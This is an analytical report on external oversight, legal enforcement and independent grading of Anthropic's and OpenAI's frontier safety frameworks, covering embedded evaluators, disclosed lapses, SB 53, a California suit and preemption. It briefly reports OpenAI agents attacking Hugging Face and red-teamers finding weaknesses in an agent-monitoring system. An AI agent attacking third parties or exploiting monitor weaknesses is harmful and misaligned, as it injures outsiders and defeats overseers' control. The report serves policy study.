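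Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. These terms are much better than those in the spring.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research in the February report | The report and a private supplement, including the survey questions | Anthropic could redact or veto it |
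| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' best internal models and some private information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not veto the report |
| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, August to October | Data on training and computing power, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose this |
| Test of Opus 5.5 before release, September | The model, for ten business days | Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text |
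| Embedded team, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |

Reuters describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. That requirement falls short of the policy's standard for a full external review, which lets Anthropic restrict only the disclosure of confidential information. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

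The choice of Accenture is more controversial. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

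The evaluators have a good point. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it could lose valuable work by publishing a damaging finding. To use Accenture for a review under its own policy, Anthropic would have to explain why a joint business group isn't a "financial interest". In mid-October, Reuters described all the partnerships except METR's as early-stage.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave, whereas Anthropic selects its evaluators, decides which tier they belong in and can presumably end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators may learn much more than those who only receive a report, but they still need the company's goodwill to stay.

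Others doubt whether evaluators can "verify" or "audit" very much yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make the structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An accountant can check whether a company's revenue was $10 billion, but an evaluator can't check a claim that a risk is "low" if the company hasn't defined the word. Cotra wants companies to make more of the evidence public so that other researchers can argue about what it means. Her argument suggests that a signed statement from an evaluator shouldn't count for much by itself, though it doesn't make embedded evaluators less useful, because somebody has to find the evidence first.

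### Does anyone check OpenAI's findings?

No outside organisation seems to review OpenAI's decisions about whether a model is High or Critical for self-improvement. The assessors OpenAI has begun to place inside the company study other subjects. OpenAI also doesn't produce periodic risk reports, so outsiders have no company-wide argument to review line by line.

Outsiders do examine some related questions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI also gave METR private information about the pace of OpenAI's progress for the Frontier Risk Report, but it did so in the spring, well before it rated any released model High.

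METR can also test public models without a company's permission. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents tests of this kind and warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. No company can veto the results, but the tests come after release and leave out internal models.

They also can't determine whether a model reaches the High threshold, because that depends on its effect inside OpenAI. An outsider would need records of how long projects took, interviews with staff and the scores of unreleased models. METR obtained much of this kind of evidence at Anthropic in 11 weeks, so a similar study should be feasible at OpenAI if the company agrees.

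## Who can hold a developer to its framework?

Nobody outside Anthropic can directly enforce its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Inside the company, several people and bodies can object, investigate or ask for a review, but few can stop a launch, and the board can change the rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy that law, and their most important promises about automated AI research are in their voluntary policies.

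### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has the most direct power, because the RSO could refuse to approve a model's development or deployment. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy and oversees whether work on the policy gets enough resources. But the RSO is an employee, and one who blocked a profitable launch would need the board's support or a boss who tolerated the decision. The policy doesn't specify who can dismiss the RSO or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

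The directors can overrule managers and, as at most companies, replace the chief executive. They get quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But they depend on managers for most of what they know.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, but it normally can't veto a launch. Its main power is its role in choosing directors, which is a slow way to correct a mistake. If the trustees objected to a launch planned for Friday, they could request a review that might take months, and later help choose directors who would decide differently about future launches.

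Staff can report possible breaches, anonymously or not, to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't work under the RSO. A complaint about the RSO must also go to someone on the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who reported from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of an employer, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help because many people would rather ask a question than accuse a colleague.

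The reporting system is weakest when the complaint is about the chief executive. Anthropic's policy guarantees that a complaint will go to a board member only if it is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the other executives presumably work for the chief executive. The public may not hear about a confirmed breach, since Anthropic says only that it "may" announce one.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and that the directors received the internal criticism of it. But the check doesn't cover whether a "low" risk rating in the report was right, and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the results.

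Anthropic can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version and list the changes, but it can do so on the day they take effect. A company can therefore drop a pledge to pause development without breaking its own policy. Requiring 60 days between publishing a change and applying it would give employees and outsiders time to object.

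OpenAI has an additional constraint from its 2025 restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, reports that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with the state that required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. OpenAI can't abolish this committee as freely as it can reword a threshold, though the committee could still make bad decisions.

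### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first updating the policy, which was arguably required.
- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
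- It had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin in the policy, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

A three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 30% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A test that allows only one attempt could therefore make the model look much less dangerous than it would be with a user who keeps trying. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

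The company responded partly by doubling the interval between tests to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Both changes had good reasons, since rushed tests tend to be poor and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. Still, it is awkward for a company to miss its own requirements, judge that this did little harm and then relax them.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much more serious problem, an eleven-month gap in its filters against help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the affected contractor platforms and that they produced around 133 million exchanges. The same fault stopped warnings from being logged, so ordinary monitoring could not reveal the gap. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it said the discovery made it more likely that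 there were other problems it didn't know about, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it had kept to the letter of its policy. It could point out that earlier versions allowed lighter controls for sufficiently trusted users, but those controls combined restricted access with monitoring. In this case the monitoring wasn't working, and outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted the contractors.

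The RSO, the board and the LTBT were all in place throughout the eleven months. They didn't help because Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so its February report did not cover them. A check of procedure would probably have missed the gap too. An auditor could have found it quickly by sending harmless test requests from every kind of account to see whether the filters responded.

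### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known accusation that a company broke its framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The group argued that OpenAI had also violated California's AI safety law, which had taken effect in January 2026.

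OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had concluded from tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

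The critics weren't persuaded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and said OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

The critics have the better argument about the framework's text. It requires safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and a company shouldn't add a condition to its rules that exempts a model in the same document that announces the model. OpenAI may have been right that the model posed little danger from misalignment, but if so, it should have amended the framework first and explained why.

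The complaint had apparently led to no public penalty or ruling by early December. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't itself sue OpenAI under this law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the attorney general enforces the law and that only whistleblowers can bring private lawsuits under it.

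### What the law adds

California's law, SB 53, applies most fully to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must describe their assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of any outside evaluators, and what they did to comply with the framework. A system card that contains this information is enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

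The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan it set a very low floor. A company can choose its own framework and change it, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it, so a company with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework.

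The fines are also small for companies of this size, at most $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53 may be most useful to employees. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees if they win. Once they have made an initial case, the company must prove that it acted lawfully. These protections are much stronger than a company's own promise not to retaliate. But the law mainly protects staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and their reports must concern a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who discovered that Anthropic had ignored a rule found only in the RSP might have to rely on the company's promise.

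The law gives limited coverage to models used only inside a company. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

SB 53 doesn't name automated AI research as a danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the law's named dangers, such as a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A misaligned successor model that escaped might qualify. But if AI progress outran safety research, or one company gained a decisive lead, the harm might not come from a single incident.

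New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and has higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. The audits could be a real improvement if auditors test whether safeguards work, but they will add less if auditors only check documents, as in Anthropic's yearly review of its procedures.

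The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory. Companies that sign must write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model they put on the market. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it will decide at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

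Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The Code also comes closest to covering automated research, because it recognises that people could lose control of AI that creates or improves other AI by itself. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so a company may have few duties for a model it uses only for its own research, even if that model does most of the work on the next product.

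| Law | Must the company publish a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | What does it report about internal use? | Maximum penalty | Does it cover automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Regular summaries of its risk assessments, to the state only | $1 million per violation | Not by name |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Broadly the same as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Not by name |
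| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary where needed, with the full version going to the AI Office | Yes, if it has signed the Code | Little about models that never reach the market | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, as a possible cause of loss of control |

### Why the companies keep two documents

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework. Under the law, Anthropic's framework is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remain in place as voluntary policies.

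The companies give similar reasons for the split. Anthropic wants the RSP to focus on the dangers it considers most important instead of covering every legal duty. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while the law defines it specifically. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires and doesn't depend on how much computing power a model took to train.

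Another good reason to keep ambitious promises separate is that legal liability discourages companies from making them. If missing a difficult security goal could lead to a fine and a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to set an easier one. A voluntary policy lets a company try things it would not accept as a legal duty.

But the split also leaves most commitments on automated AI research without direct legal force. Anthropic describes its compliance framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its threshold for automated research is in the RSP, along with its commitments to publish regular risk reports, get outside reviews and delay development in some circumstances. If Anthropic skipped its next risk report, it would break its own policy but probably not California's law.

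OpenAI's legal framework covers self-improvement in released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, when the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in its separate Preparedness Framework, so the attorney general couldn't easily use SB 53 to enforce it.

A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would also be harder to bring now. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that OpenAI had to follow by law, but three months later OpenAI designated a different document.

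When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months afterwards, it openly dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 didn't prevent this because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The law wouldn't necessarily have prevented Anthropic from dropping a pledge in its compliance framework either, since companies can revise those documents too, but they have to publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days.

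SB 53 may still apply to some statements in companies' voluntary documents, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's February risk report, which described the filters incorrectly, is a possible example. But the law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and Anthropic could argue that it didn't know about the error, so the prohibition is less useful against a company that fails to check its statements than against one that lies.

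### California's case against OpenAI

California is also relying on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

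The suit could have much larger consequences than a fine under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also argues that the company's safety promises were deceptive.

The claim about deception matters most for voluntary frameworks. A company may have no legal duty to promise to monitor every agent. But if it publicly promises this while knowing that many agents run unmonitored, the promise could become evidence against it. This would help hold a company to honest descriptions of what it does today, but would be less useful for enforcing a promise about the future that the company later openly withdraws.

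OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes the last point. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other limited material, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relies on CyberScoop's reporting. No court has tested any of these claims.

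OpenAI is right that other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, but that is a weak defence if OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate. Its alleged stonewalling may matter more in the long run. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened after a public attack, it will have even more trouble judging whether a company has quietly passed a research threshold.

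### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws, but it had not displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

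An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that this exceeds the agency's power. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the past year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws has been a statute.

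Political pressure has been more effective against laws that states haven't yet passed. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. In February, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

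Congress could override the states more decisively. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws described above.

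Much would depend on what counts as "new". SB 53 might survive because it is already in force, while the Illinois audits, due in 2028, would be more vulnerable. On 19 November, however, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep more protective ones. That would be much better for the state laws, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. The answer isn't obvious if, for example, a state requires audits while the federal law requires faster incident reports and sets larger fines.

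Even a temporary freeze could matter a lot. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, as saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Anthropic's RSP, which has gone through nine versions in slightly more than three years, supports his point. A freeze would be easier to defend if Congress passed strong federal rules at the same time, since developers would then have a single standard to follow.

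The new Congress may be less willing to limit the states. Democrats won large majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what the party will do about AI, and that states may act faster.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and that the companies would voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". The accord also covers external auditors and board committees.

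The accord has no legal force of its own. A company that ignored it would not be fined, and the accord doesn't override SB 53 or any other state law. It may change little for Anthropic, which already has an internal system for enforcing its policy. It could matter more for a company with weaker arrangements, particularly if the promised auditor gets to test safeguards. But the companies can still decide how much an auditor can see and what happens if the findings are bad.

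## How do independent assessments rate the frameworks?

Independent graders give all the frameworks low marks. Anthropic ranks first in the two main comparisons, with 34% in one that grades only the text of its policy and a C+ in one that also grades the company's conduct. Both grades predate Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold and its November announcement that it had met the threshold.

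### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The more detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published a framework. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, under four headings that count equally:

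- how a company identifies risks;
- how it decides what risk is acceptable and sets its thresholds;
- which safeguards it promises, and how it checks them;
- who makes decisions, and who can challenge them.

Each criterion has a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored the fourth, and two more checked everything for consistency. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree with a score.

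Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. They are low partly because the graders chose an aspirational standard. But a company that matched whichever existing framework scored best on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some of those promises may be easy to make, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and strict controls on dangerous models are easier to promise if a company is unlikely to build one soon. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to yearly external audits and came third overall with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write G42's framework.

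The gap between ordinary and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a framework combining the best existing practices would score 75%. For risk analysis, which includes thresholds, the figures are 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt risk committees and auditors like those at banks, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

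Anthropic's scores are out of date. The graders used version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which still contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic received 50% for that pledge, and a zero would have lowered its overall score by about 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI. The rewritten policy would gain points elsewhere. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings, but Anthropic's current policy lets its formal reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. OpenAI's scores are more current, since it was apparently still using the graded framework in November 2026.

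METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* can be used to compare the wording of the same twelve companies' policies, but it doesn't grade them. It lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. An earlier GovAI proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), sets out seven criteria and 21 indicators that others can use to grade frameworks from A to F, but includes only sample grades as illustrations.

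### One grade, step by step

One of SaferAI's criteria asks whether a company defines its thresholds in numbers. In the version the graders read, Anthropic's upper threshold for AI research was a year in which the best model's "effective training compute" grew as much as it normally would in two. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. (The example in its current policy uses ninefold growth.)

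The graders called this threshold "quite precisely defined" but gave Anthropic only 25% on the criterion, because the company hadn't explained how it would measure the growth and its thresholds for other dangers had no numbers. The table shows how three other companies scored on the same criterion.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | Score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years' growth in effective computing power within one year | 25% | No method of measurement, and no numbers for other dangers |
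| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 25% | A baseline, but too little detail, and no numbers for some other dangers |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | 10% | No figure for "substantially" or for the historical rates |
| Amazon | AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous models | 25% | Plans to measure how much a model helps attackers, but no figure for how much help is too much |

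Amazon scored 25% because it plans controlled trials on weapons and cyberattacks, not because of its AI research threshold, which contains no number. Each score covers all the dangers in a framework, so readers can't use this score to rank the companies' AI research thresholds.

The overall score is even less informative about them. This criterion counts for about 2.2% of the total (0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25), because it makes up 45% of the marks for thresholds, which make up 30% of a larger group, which makes up 65% of one of the four equally weighted headings. If Anthropic had written a perfect numerical threshold for every danger, its total would have risen from 34% to about 36%.

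Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is also too small to mean much. Moving a single score on this criterion from 25% to 50% changes the total by about half a point, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders could disagree about the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed". The arithmetic also contains small errors. Under the published weights, Google DeepMind's three scores for thresholds come to 21%, but SaferAI gives 24%.

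A more serious limitation is that the graders check whether a framework contains a number, not whether the number is a good one. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind because "a fifth of the time" is more precise than "substantially". But if a company's rate of progress doubled, it would still be far below OpenAI's threshold, while many people would say it had passed Google DeepMind's. A company can therefore score better on this criterion with a threshold that gives a later warning.

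The written comments are more useful than the scores. The graders noted that Anthropic's old policy set no standard for safeguards on using models in AI research, and said such a standard should cover use inside the company. They praised Google DeepMind for explaining why a model that speeds up research needs strong protection against theft, and for considering the company's own pace of research as well as test results. OpenAI got 10% on the corresponding security criterion because it listed security practices without defining how much protection would be enough.

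### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including harm that AI is already causing, whistleblower protection and safety frameworks. The institute collected evidence until 3 June, so the grades reflect Anthropic's February rewrite but not its July revision.

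Seven reviewers assigned the grades. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Another is Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, whose colleague Nathan Calvin had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Experts can consider things a checklist would miss, but readers can't trace a grade to a particular sentence the way they can with SaferAI's grades.

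The table shows the five companies that appear in both comparisons.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |

Meta and Google DeepMind rank in opposite order in the two assessments because the two organisations measure different things. Meta's framework describes in more detail than Google DeepMind's how its models could lead to a catastrophe, and SaferAI gives credit for that. The institute also considers factors such as published safety research and outside testing. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral, which SaferAI didn't grade, an F both overall and for their frameworks, and notes that neither has published a full framework.

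Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. A few indicators also have little to do with how safely a company works, such as whether it answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company could have good reasons not to sign the statement and still run careful tests.

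On automated research, the Future of Life Institute commends Anthropic for solid evaluations of what its models can do by themselves and criticises xAI for providing no data. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to levels of risk, and that OpenAI assess the dangers of using a model widely inside the company before doing so. The recommendation to OpenAI may matter more for this threshold than any change in its wording, because internal use comes before release.

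In April 2026, UC Berkeley separately assessed risk management at several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

None of the graded companies seems to have published a detailed reply to its score from either organisation. Some do help with the institute's research by answering its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time for the December 2025 edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it in 2026. Companies can use the survey to supply evidence that isn't otherwise public, but not to contest a grade.

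### Have companies kept their promises?

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A framework can also score poorly because lawyers limited what the company could promise, even though the company may be more careful in practice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

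Outsiders can more easily show that a company has weakened its promises than that it has broken them, because anyone can compare two versions of a document. SaferAI compared the versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes.

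Google DeepMind made its AI research threshold vaguer. Its earlier framework described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 it dropped the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". If outsiders found that Google DeepMind's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, the company would have been very close to its old threshold. Under the new wording, it could argue that it was well short of the threshold or already past it.

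The company may have had a good reason for the change, since doubling was only an example and it may have decided that it was the wrong one. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log or an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. They contrast this with Anthropic's lengthy explanation of why it had dropped its pledge to pause.

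The institute's 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. The companies' retreats differ more than the reviewers' summary suggests. The finding is clearest for Anthropic, while OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at its Critical level, despite its clause on rivals.

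### Levels of risk or levels of ability?

Both organisations want companies to tie their thresholds to levels of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but companies mostly define thresholds by what a model can do. The two approaches can lead to different assessments of the same model. For example, expanding access from 1,000 vetted users to 100 million anonymous ones raises the risk without changing the model's abilities.

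Any company that releases a powerful model has accepted some risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should write down how much, because otherwise outsiders can only guess from a company's choice of safeguards, and they won't notice if it accepts more risk the following year. As an example of a written limit, they give a chance of less than 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. To apply the limit, a company would describe how a model could cause that much harm, find the level of ability at which this becomes likely enough to matter, and choose safeguards that keep the risk below the limit.

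No company scored above 10% on expressing acceptable risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI gives rough numbers for severe harm but doesn't specify what chance of it would be too high.

The argument for using ability levels is that nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of harm well enough. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Cohere leaves several dangers out of its framework partly because it considers research on their likelihood methodologically immature. A company required to give a probability anyway may choose one that lets it release its model. Outsiders can at least repeat a test of what the model can do.

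Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and a company multiplies their probabilities to estimate a risk of one in 20,000 a year. Its limit is one in 10,000, so the AI model seems acceptable. But if each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. The true risk could range from about one in 180,000 to one in 2,200, so the company wouldn't know whether it had exceeded its limit.

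This is a strong objection to letting a calculated probability alone decide a launch, but SaferAI doesn't propose that. In its scheme, abilities remain the main warning sign, and the company uses the risk limit to explain why it set the threshold where it did. This narrows the disagreement, since a company can test abilities and still publish how much risk it is willing to accept.

The likelihood of harm from automated AI research is especially difficult to estimate because the harm depends on what the research produces and who gets it. Ability levels also have less of their usual advantage here, since Anthropic's tests had saturated and its November announcement relied partly on forecasts.

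Anthropic already judges likelihood when it calls the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "low" or "very low". It could replace those words with a range, such as one in 10,000 to one in 100 a year. A range that wide would be a poor basis for approving a model, but if the next report raised the lower end to one in 1,000, readers would know roughly how much more risk the company thought it was taking. They can't learn that from a change from "very low" to "low".
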